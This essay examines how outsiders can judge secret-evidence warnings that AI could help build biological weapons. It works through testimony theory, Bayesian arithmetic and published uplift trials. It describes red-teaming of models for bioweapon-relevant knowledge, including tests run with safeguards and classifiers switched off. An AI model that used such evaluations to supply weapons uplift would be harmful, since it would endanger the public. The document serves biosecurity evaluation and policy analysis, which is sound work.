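# How outsiders should weigh expert warnings about AI and biological weapons when the evidence is secret

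## Why the evidence is withheld and how testimony can still count

Since 2023, AI companies, scientists and government officials have publicly disagreed about whether AI models could help someone build a biological weapon. Some warn that the models already can or soon will, while others say the danger is small. The evidence on both sides often stays private because its holders think it too dangerous to publish, the law restricts it, or a company treats it as confidential. Legislators, journalists and other readers must then decide how much to believe a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. Philosophers discuss this as a problem of *testimony*, which here means any assertion that someone offers as a reason for others to believe it, whether or not in a formal hearing.

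In a typical case from 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, which its policy ties partly to a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities. The company's tests had not definitively shown that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but the company could not rule out that further tests would. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes this decision and similar ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also notes that developers report the results of biological tests in varying detail and withhold some entirely. As a result, the public learns that a company is worried, but often not much about why.

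Anthropic is the *claimant* here, meaning the person or body that says a risk does or doesn't exist, based on evidence others cannot see. An *outsider* is anyone who has to judge the claim without that evidence.

### Reasons for withholding

The reason for secrecy most specific to this subject is the *information hazard*, which is true information that could cause harm if it spread. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 after reading Western biomedical publications, though the planned attack never took place. The paper also sets out how RAND, an American research organisation, could decide what its biosecurity researchers may publish. A project team answers a short questionnaire with its proposal and a longer one within eight weeks of starting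 work, then repeats both at the end. The team scores the likelihood and severity of misuse on five-point scales, and the two scores together give the project a rating from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work is published as normal. For riskier work the team may have to leave out methods or data, and in rare cases the project stops. Managers and an independent body review the team's answers.

An outsider cannot confirm that a withheld passage is hazardous without reading it. But an outsider can ask whether the claimant has a written procedure for deciding what to withhold, whether it existed before the result came in, and whether anyone outside the project applied it. The answers need not contain any biology. RAND's scheme also has steps between publishing everything and publishing nothing, so a claimant who will not even give the number of people in a trial owes a better explanation than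 one who has cut the laboratory protocols. Atanda and colleagues concede that the scheme still relies heavily on researchers policing themselves.

Legal limits are easier to check, because anyone can read the law. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or publish what they find, may unintentionally break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. The risk is greatest in tests of *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. Researchers therefore often test people on harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Outsiders can also ask whether anyone has run the real experiment. If legal worries kept everyone from running it, there is no hidden result, only an extrapolation from the stand-in, and the person making the claim can say so without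 endangering anyone.

Classification leaves outsiders with less information than any other reason for withholding evidence. Governments often classify the relevant data, particularly data on how states use AI, and people without clearance can seldom confirm more than that a document exists and which agency holds it.

Commercial confidentiality is the easiest reason to overuse. Developers disclose only part of what they know about a model's training data, safety problems and internal test results. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep training data secret, including intellectual property and the security of the model, but add that secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as the use of unlicensed material. The company itself usually decides when confidentiality applies. About the best an outsider can do is check whether a competitor has published the same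 kind of figure without coming to harm. If one has, confidentiality is a less convincing reason for withholding the figure.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a standard four-level ladder of disclosure for evidence that is hazardous or commercially confidential. A small pilot in the same paper gives some reason to doubt that secrecy is the main obstacle to outside checking. Navaie examined ten published papers on AI alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems' behaviour compatible with human values. Nine discussed their own limitations in substance, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Anyone could read these papers, so the result suggests that publishing evidence makes outside checking possible but does not ensure that it happens. This is thin evidence, because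 a single coder assessed only ten papers, and their topic was not biology.

### When to believe a witness

David Hume set the stricter of the two classic standards in *Of Miracles*. He argued that people trust testimony only because they have observed that reports usually match the facts, so nobody should believe a report more than the record of similar reports supports. He considered testimony suspect when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or insist too violently. These grounds for suspicion still apply largely unchanged. For full assurance, he also wanted witnesses with a reputation to lose, testifying to events so public that a lie would certainly be exposed. Secret evidence removes that last safeguard, because someone who overstates the result of a private test is unlikely to be found out, at least for a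 time.

Hume accepted that an unfamiliar claim could be true. He mentions an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned justly, because nothing in his experience resembled frost, but the reports were true. An outsider who has never heard of an AI-assisted biological attack is in much the same position. The lack of precedent justifies asking for strong testimony, but it is only a weak reason to think the testimony is wrong.

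The rival standard starts from trust. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764), Thomas Reid objected to the demand that people prove a mental faculty reliable before relying on it. Any such proof would use reasoning, and if people may rely on reasoning without first proving it reliable, they have no ground for refusing the same trust to their other faculties. Reid also held that people have an inborn tendency to believe what others tell them. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* restates this as a rule to accept what others assert unless something one has learned counts against it. Children follow the rule without limit, and adults learn to resist it. Adults may learn different exceptions, so two of them can respond quite differently to the same warning.

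C. A. J. Coady defended default trust in testimony in his 1992 book *Testimony*. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, groups him with Tyler Burge and Richard Foley and traces their shared position to a shortage of evidence, since no adult or child seems to have personally checked enough reports to infer that testimony is generally reliable. If trust required that inference, people would have to give up most of what they believe. Goldman is not sure the shortage is real. A small child who hears someone talk about the cat can see the cat and see that the speaker sees it too, and so may gather good evidence early on that people talk about what they know. Even if Goldman is right, the child's evidence comes from cases in which the listener could also look, so it transfers poorly to a report on a test that nobody else may inspect.

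Both camps agree that facts about the speaker can override the starting point. Goldman imagines a man resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He may reasonably believe the speaker until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. An outsider cannot check secret evidence directly, so he has to find some other way to learn whether the speaker is in a position to know. Default trust is therefore a reason not to dismiss a warning merely because its evidence is secret, but it does not determine how much weight the warning should carry once the outsider knows who is speaking and why.

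Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson who cannot follow an expert's reasons can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. These second-hand reasons bear on whether the expert has done the work, but they do not strengthen the case for the claim, which remains as strong as the expert's own evidence. Hardwig thinks it is rational to believe an expert on this basis, and often more rational than thinking for oneself, since otherwise people would become less rational as their society came to know more. He points to a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. When the evidence is secret, outsiders should therefore ask about the inquiry, including whether the claimant ran a test, on how many people, and for how long. A claimant can usually answer these questions safely.

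Hardwig says a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. He adds that such suspicions matter less among experts, who can test each other's arguments on the merits and will detect a colleague's bias. Secrecy weakens this check, because a virologist who has not seen the data is close to being a layperson about what they show, and has to consider the motives of the person making the claim like everybody else.

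In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi raises a more radical doubt, citing evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts are prone to much the same biases. This doubt is strongest against forecasts. An outsider can accept an expert's report that a model was observed to answer certain questions correctly without accepting the expert's judgement, made under uncertainty, that the model would help a novice build a weapon.

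### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. Trusting experts by default cannot settle this, because it favours both equally. He lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Secrecy weakens some of these kinds of evidence more than others.

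Secrecy most weakens an outsider's ability to judge experts by their arguments. Goldman already doubted that laypeople could assess an expert's premises for themselves, and he put more hope in the indirect method of watching a debate to see whether one expert rebuts every point while the other cannot. This method can mislead when the evidence is secret, because an opponent cannot rebut data she has never seen, and the claimant may look unbeaten only for that reason. Outsiders can still apply it to the part of the debate that rests on public facts. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think obtaining equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures remain serious obstacles for a novice, and an outsider can see how each side deals with that argument.

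Agreement among experts counts only where the others have seen the evidence or have some of their own. Goldman compares experts who merely defer to another to disciples who believe whatever their guru believes. A listener who has heard the guru learns nothing more from them. Outsiders can still check credentials, since degrees and posts are public, but these are evidence of general competence and reveal little about one hidden result. An appraisal by someone who has inspected that result is worth more.

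Secrecy hardly affects the evidence about an expert's interests. Outsiders can often find out who pays the person making a claim, and Goldman thinks this is among the easier things for a layperson to learn about an expert. He cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38 percent of the nonprofit-sponsored papers reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. It is harder to judge how much a particular interest should reduce trust in a claim.

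Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all, and outsiders can still check them when the evidence is secret, though only later. In 2001 ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A person who keeps getting such questions right must have knowledge that the onlooker lacks. A claim based on secret evidence can be checked this way only if it implies something the public can later observe. The public could check a prediction that next year's models will pass a named test, but not a remark that private results are "concerning", however sincere.

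*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique, accepts that laypeople cannot settle expert disputes for themselves, but doubts that assessing the people who testify will reliably move anyone from doubt to a better justified judgement. This worry is fair here, because most of the arguments are withheld and agreement is hard to interpret. It justifies small changes in belief rather than none, since interests and track records can still distinguish a good witness from a bad one.

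### How far to move

Goldman also states the rule for turning testimony into a change of belief. The listener compares how probable the testimony would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. Dividing the one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*, and then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior* is the probability the outsider gave the claim before hearing the testimony, and the *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. The *odds* are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

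Suppose an outsider thinks it 20 percent likely that an AI model gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon. A witness from the company then says that it does, but cannot show the evidence. The outsider judges that the witness would be 90 percent likely to say this if it were true, and 30 percent likely if it were false, whether from error, excess caution or self-interest. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. The prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the posterior odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the probability rises to 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43 percent.

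In whole numbers, 20 out of 100 such claims are true, and the witness warns about 18 of them. The witness also warns about 24 of the 80 false claims, so 18 of the 42 warnings are true. In the 58 cases where the witness says nothing, only 2 of the claims are true, so an outsider who expected to hear a warning and heard none should lower their estimate that the claim is true from 20 percent to about 3 percent.

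Hume's best-known test fits this arithmetic. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that the witness was deceiving or mistaken, or that it had happened. Here the false warnings outnumber the true ones by 24 to 18, so the outsider should not yet believe the witness outright. But the outsider's belief has more than doubled, and a legislator deciding on precautions may care more about that increase than about whether the belief exceeds 50 percent.

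In real cases, people mostly argue about the 0.3, the chance that the witness would give the warning even if there were no danger. If the outsider thinks secrecy makes exaggeration safer and raises that figure to 0.5, the same warning raises belief to only 31 percent. If the witness almost never raised false alarms and the figure were 0.025, the warning would raise belief to 90 percent. The figure also depends on how the claim is worded. Anthropic said that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. A careful company might well say that about a harmless model, so the statement is weaker evidence of danger than a flat assertion would be.

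The 20 percent is an illustration. A real prior should draw on the public evidence, which was mixed in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. One recent uplift study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks, while earlier studies, with small samples and weaker models, had found little or no effect. Two reasonable people could form different priors from that record, and the same warning would move both in the same direction but still leave them with different estimates.

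### What secrecy itself shows

Secrecy should change how much outsiders believe a warning only to the extent that its likelihood differs depending on whether the warning is true or false. People often react to the secrecy before they consider the claim, and they think only about how experts would behave if the warning were true. Sceptics say the experts would publish their evidence, while believers say they would hide it because it would be dangerous. Neither group considers how the experts would behave if the warning were false.

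The table starts from the 43 percent the outsider reached after the warning and adds that the claimant is withholding the evidence. The probabilities are invented.

| Situation | Withholds if true | Withholds if false | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule keeps nearly all biological results private | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 43% |
| The claimant publishes results that turn out harmless | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 53% |
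| The claimant could safely publish an edited version | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 27% |

The believer's premise holds in both of the top rows, where a true finding stays secret nine times in ten, but belief rises in only one of them. The sceptic is right in the bottom row because a claimant with real evidence had a safe way to show some of it and would probably have used it. The table does not apply if the original 0.9 and 0.3 already described a warning that came without evidence, because an outsider who used it would then count the secrecy twice.

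The stated reason for withholding evidence helps to estimate the missing probability. A classification rule or publication policy that covers a whole category of results, whatever they show, pushes the ratio towards 1. When withholding is discretionary, the ratio can move away from 1, and a company's past conduct gives some idea of the direction. If a company published its tests in detail when the results were reassuring, and now withholds results because it says they are hazardous, the hazard is somewhat more believable.

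The danger of publishing evidence is a weaker reason to withhold it when it supports a reassurance than when it supports a warning. If a model really is no help, its failed answers are of little use to an attacker. The test questions may still be sensitive, but the company could normally release the scores and the number of people tested. Unless a blanket rule or a contract explains the secrecy, it should usually count somewhat against the reassurance.

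## Anthropic's 2023 warning to the US Senate

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned a US Senate subcommittee that AI models might soon help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. He relied partly on a six-month study whose details Anthropic withheld. In the more than three years since, other researchers have published trials that outsiders can use to check parts of the warning.

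Amodei (2023) wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had studied whether AI models could supply it, and found that the models of the day could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that the models he expected in two to three years would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" without appropriate guardrails. He offered any interested senator a more detailed private briefing, and wrote that Anthropic had briefed a number of officials and private research institutes, all of whom found the results disquieting.

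The public account of the study is Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a blog post from the day after the hearing. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it do harm. Anthropic and its experts spent more than 150 hours red teaming a version of its model without the monitoring that protects the public product. The model sometimes produced detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge. This was rare in most of the areas they studied but common in others, and larger models did better. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious user's work compared with the internet alone and make some tasks possible for the first time, but that both effects were "likely small today".

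Anthropic called the details of its findings highly sensitive and withheld the test questions. It also left out the scores, the number of experts and the size of the gap between larger and smaller models, all of which it could probably have published safely. It had built quantitative tests, so it presumably had figures to give. The company still wanted to measure how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine. This suggests that its comparison with the internet was the experts' judgement and that nobody had yet measured the difference.

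The warning changed as other people passed it on. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that Amodei left the condition about guardrails out of his spoken remarks at the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session and had read the written version, said that several witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that they might come sooner. His version turned a risk within two to three years into an event within two. Reuters reported that Amodei said AI was not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon, which is more reassuring than his written claim that models could already supply some of the steps. Anyone who met the warning second-hand may therefore have been weighing a different claim from the one Amodei wrote.

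### Observation, extrapolation and policy

Amodei's testimony combines an observation about the models of 2023, an extrapolation to the models of 2025 and 2026, and a conclusion about policy. The secret study is mainly evidence for the observation. Only the people involved in the study knew which questions the experts had asked and how good the answers were, so a senator had to trust Anthropic's account or accept the private briefing. But the observation was also modest, since chatbots were already answering difficult questions in many fields and it would have been odd if they had failed at every hard question in this one.

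Amodei explained the reasoning behind the extrapolation in public. He estimated an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates give growth by a factor of roughly 6 to 20 in one year, or about 30 to 400 in two. Outsiders could compare each rate with public data.

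Outsiders could find no link in the testimony between that growth and the missing steps. A model trained with a hundred times the resources will probably know more biology, but Amodei did not explain why a hundred times would be enough, rather than ten or ten thousand. The secret study helps a little, since it found that larger models did better, but it could not show when they would be good enough.

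Amodei asked Congress to secure the supply chain for chips and AI models, to require safety tests before companies release new models, and to fund research on measurement. Whether these are good ideas does not depend on anything secret. Even a senator who doubted the extrapolation might have wanted the tests, because they would help settle whether it was right. Amodei conceded that strict testing could slow AI development substantially and that bad actors might build, steal or repurpose a model anyway, so a senator who believed the extrapolation might still have objected.

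### The Senate forum in December

On 6 December 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer held a forum on the gravest risks from AI. One participant was Rocco Casagrande, executive chair of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm that Anthropic had asked to red-team its models. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (Casagrande, 2023) gives much more detail about method than Anthropic had given. His team wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon and asked the models each one at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they got almost every question right at least some of the time, and some critical questions right nearly every time.

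His team also tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought that the same study would probably have found little risk a year earlier, and that models able to give real help might already exist a year after it. These results were better public evidence for the extrapolation than Amodei's figures on chips, because they showed improvement on the relevant questions. But they came without scores, and a single measured improvement does not establish how fast models will improve next.

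Casagrande was probably describing the same study, or part of it, since Gryphon had started work in February 2023 at Anthropic's request. His account should not count as independent confirmation, because any flaw in the questions or the marking would have misled both men in the same way.

The forum also heard from a sceptic, Alexander Titus, a scientist at the University of Southern California and a member of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD*, Titus (2023) said every assessment he had seen indicated that language models could pull together information an attacker might find useful, but he objected that nobody had shown that this increased the risk. Each time he met a red team, he asked how much of the model's knowledge was already on the internet, and to his knowledge no one had made the comparison. He also warned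 that needless restrictions would lead to deaths by holding back new medicines and food production. Titus disagreed with Amodei and Casagrande less than it seemed, because he was worried mainly about AI designing an entirely new pathogen, while they were talking about help with known ones.

The two men largely agreed about what evidence was missing. Casagrande told the forum that no one had yet run an experiment large enough to establish how much the models could help an attacker. He mentioned one small comparison that RAND had run with his team. According to his preliminary account, groups with an AI model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than groups without one, but not the scientific side.

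### Tests of the 2023 models

RAND published the final results in January 2024, and they were less striking. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 main teams of three researchers play the attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had an AI model. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours per member, or 240 hours in total. Anthropic reported about 150 hours for its study. Eight experts in biology and security scored the plans on a nine-point scale.

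Plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). The published team scores are reasonably compatible with effects from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better (the 95 percent confidence interval). A trial this small could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Mouton and colleagues thought that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary searches.

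Casagrande's early result held up, at best, for one of the models. Teams using that model matched or beat the internet-only team on operational planning in all four scenarios, while teams using the other model fell behind in two. An outsider who had accepted the preliminary account in December would have had to abandon much of it a month later. Casagrande had called the finding preliminary and noted the small number of teams, which was the right reason to give it little weight.

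The other test of that period, described in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), was larger. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Participants had up to five hours to answer written questions about five stages of making a biological threat. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although it conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been significant had it tested total accuracy alone. The text gives no confidence intervals. OpenAI acknowledged that a sample of 100 could detect only very large effects.

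The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary one. This makes it impossible to tell whether the experts gained more because of their training or because of the model they used. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the RAND and OpenAI trials had limitations too serious for their results to be treated as conclusive, and that the trials were mainly useful for designing better research.

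Both trials used models from the summer of 2023, so they are relevant to Amodei's observation but cannot test his extrapolation. Their results are compatible with what he told the senators, because a model can answer some hard questions correctly without making a whole plan noticeably better, and Anthropic had itself called the effects small. However, OpenAI's researchers weakened one of his premises when they found that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than they had expected. This leaves fewer steps for which an attacker would need a model or an expert.

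### Tests of the 2025 models

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, came closest to testing the practical fear behind the extrapolation. Their trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, at the start of Amodei's window of two to three years. They had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempt five tasks in a real laboratory, as a safe stand-in for making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

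Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate is taken as 6.6 percent, that interval corresponds to a completion rate with AI of anywhere from under 2 percent to about 17 percent. The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish the work, but it does not rule out that AI more than doubled their chances.

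Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. It would therefore return a null result about 64 percent of the time if AI doubled the odds of success, and about 95 percent of the time if AI made no difference. Dividing 0.64 by 0.95 gives the likelihood ratio described in the previous section, roughly 0.67. An outsider who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should have lowered the probability of a doubling from 50 percent to about 40 percent, or somewhat further because the actual counts slightly favored the group without AI.

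Other measures from the same trial leaned in AI's favour. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered beforehand, but it is a fair reason to think the true effect is more likely positive than zero.

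A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory points weakly in the same direction. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten novices a common laboratory procedure. Three of the five with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who used the internet without AI. After a second attempt, the paper reports totals of four with AI and three without, although the individual results it describes add up to only two without. Staff also helped people who got stuck. With only ten participants, one person's good or bad day could have changed the overall result.

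The effect was large on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent when they used leading models from the first half of 2025. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison.

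The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose by a little over three times, which is still a substantial gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a later review, repeats the looser wording. Of the 57 participants, ten people without a scientific background did the six written and multiple-choice benchmarks, while the other 47 typically did a single coding task each. The gain is too large to dismiss for that reason, but its exact size is less certain than a total of 57 suggests.

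### Why the results differ

The trials differ in the age of the models, in whether safeguards were on, and in what people had to produce.

| Trial | Models | Safeguards | What people produced | Part of the 2023 claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Summer 2023 | On | A written plan | Whether the steps that models could already fill in were any help |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, mid-2023 | Off for experts, on for students | Written answers | The same, for finding information |
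| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Classifiers off | Completed laboratory work | The extrapolation, for practical skill |
| Zhang and colleagues | First half of 2025 | On | Answers and computer code | The extrapolation, for knowledge |

Better models probably explain much of the difference between the weak results of 2024 and the strong result on computer-based work. They cannot explain why Hong and colleagues found so little, because participants in that study used models about as old as those in the computer-based study. The obvious explanation is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up by doing something or watching someone else do it. Participants in both groups of the Hong study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

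Bad advice also contributed. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often been wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The null result of 2025 would probably still hold for newer models if poor manual skill had been the only obstacle, but wrong answers were an obstacle too, so the result is likely to go out of date sooner. Novices may still be unable to follow better advice.

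Some biosecurity scientists think people have always overestimated the practical obstacle. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that a lack of such experience is a poor safeguard. The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group kept cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult for beginners. But only about one in 15 of the group finished the core sequence, even with the materials and a fully equipped laboratory provided.

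How much AI adds also depends on what the comparison group already has. On one of the eight benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, novices with AI did no better than those without it, scoring 0.53 against 0.58. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper for that task, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage. The result is harder to interpret because part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests. RAND had seen something similar in 2023, when an extra team of experienced AI users earned the highest score, mainly by reading published research carefully. AI may help novices partly by leading them to the right document faster.

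### How far the warning came true

Amodei's observation has held up well. Casagrande described the tests behind it, and Titus accepted it but doubted its importance. The 2024 trials found effects about as small as Anthropic had suggested.

Anthropic's extrapolation was right about the direction and, for knowledge, roughly right about the timing. By mid-2025 AI was giving novices a large advantage on computer-based biology problems. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models working alone now match or exceed human experts on a benchmark of tasks that need both biology and programming, and that one model wrote and ran a routine laboratory procedure on a robot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work in which current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus.

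The public evidence does not show that AI has supplied everything a novice would need. The one large laboratory trial found no detectable increase in completed work, and it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It also tested models from the very start of a window that ran until July 2026, so it cannot show what models from the last months of that window could do. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection compared its Beam model with a rival, Kimi K3, as an aid to novices planning on paper, and concluded that neither gave material help. This later trial adds little evidence because it had few participants and one extreme result, and it tested no laboratory work. Anthropic's own trials with experts, covered in a later section, suggest more help at the planning stage.

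In hindsight, a senator in 2023 would have been right to accept the observation, give the extrapolation some weight as an informed guess, and judge the policy proposals on their merits. The trend proved real, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the whole warning because the study was secret. It would also have been a mistake to take the warning as proof that novices would be able to make weapons by 2026, which goes well beyond anything the public trials have since found.

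It is hard to be more exact because "fill in all the missing pieces" has no agreed meaning. The list of pieces is secret, so outsiders cannot count how many are left. Amodei did not say how reliable an answer had to be. The models that Casagrande tested in 2023 had nearly met a standard of one correct answer in ten attempts, but no model may ever meet a standard of being right every time. It is also unclear whose gaps the models were supposed to fill, and a trained biologist lacks far fewer pieces than a novice. The testimony describes the pieces as items of knowledge in one sentence and as the technical capability to carry out an attack in the next. Supporters of the warning can therefore cite the computer-based study, while sceptics can cite the laboratory trial.

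Amodei's warning is also hard to check because it described what might happen without guardrails, and companies have since added them, including the stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. If no attack has taken place, he may have been wrong about the models, or the safeguards may have worked. Researchers can address this ambiguity by testing models with the safeguards off, as Hong and colleagues did with the classifiers.

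Anthropic could have made the prediction much easier to check without publishing anything dangerous. It could have given its questions to a trusted outside body and predicted, for example, that by July 2026 some model would answer at least 95 percent of them correctly in nine out of ten attempts. It could also have predicted how many novices would complete a harmless laboratory task, and stated the probability it meant by "substantial risk", since one forecaster might use that phrase for 30 percent and another for 80 percent.

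## The 2025 forecasting study and what a track record can show

Amodei's warning to the Senate was a single forecast without a stated probability. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which contained forecasts on the same subject that outsiders could at least partly score. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated how that probability would change in 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some new ability by early 2026.

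The median expert put the risk for the year at 0.3 percent. The median rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to do this well until after 2030. The institute then checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

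The experts thought safeguards could undo most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but it fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also hardened their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### What the missed date shows

The participants' forecasts were more than five years too late for something that happened within months. This counts against the suspicion that biosecurity experts exaggerate what AI can do, and it fits an earlier pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a tournament from 2022. Superforecasters in that tournament gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to the gold-level result that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.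 Across four measures of AI progress, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. An outsider who had used the 2025 panel's dates to dismiss a company's warning about its next model would have been wrong to do so. Companies have an advantage on this kind of question because they can test models that nobody else has seen.

The 2025 error counts as one miss rather than 68 separate ones, because the panelists all judged the same test from much the same public information. A result that surprised one of them was likely to surprise most.

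The missed date affects how to read the panel's risk estimates, but it doesn't test them. A person who held both medians, 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists by early 2026, must have thought a match by then was at most 20 percent likely. A 20 percent chance of a 1.5 percent risk already accounts for the whole 0.3 percent. After learning that AI had passed the mark, that person should have raised the estimate to 1.5 percent. Group medians need not be as consistent as one person's probabilities, but the panel's 0.3 percent clearly rested on an assumption about AI that was out of date within months.

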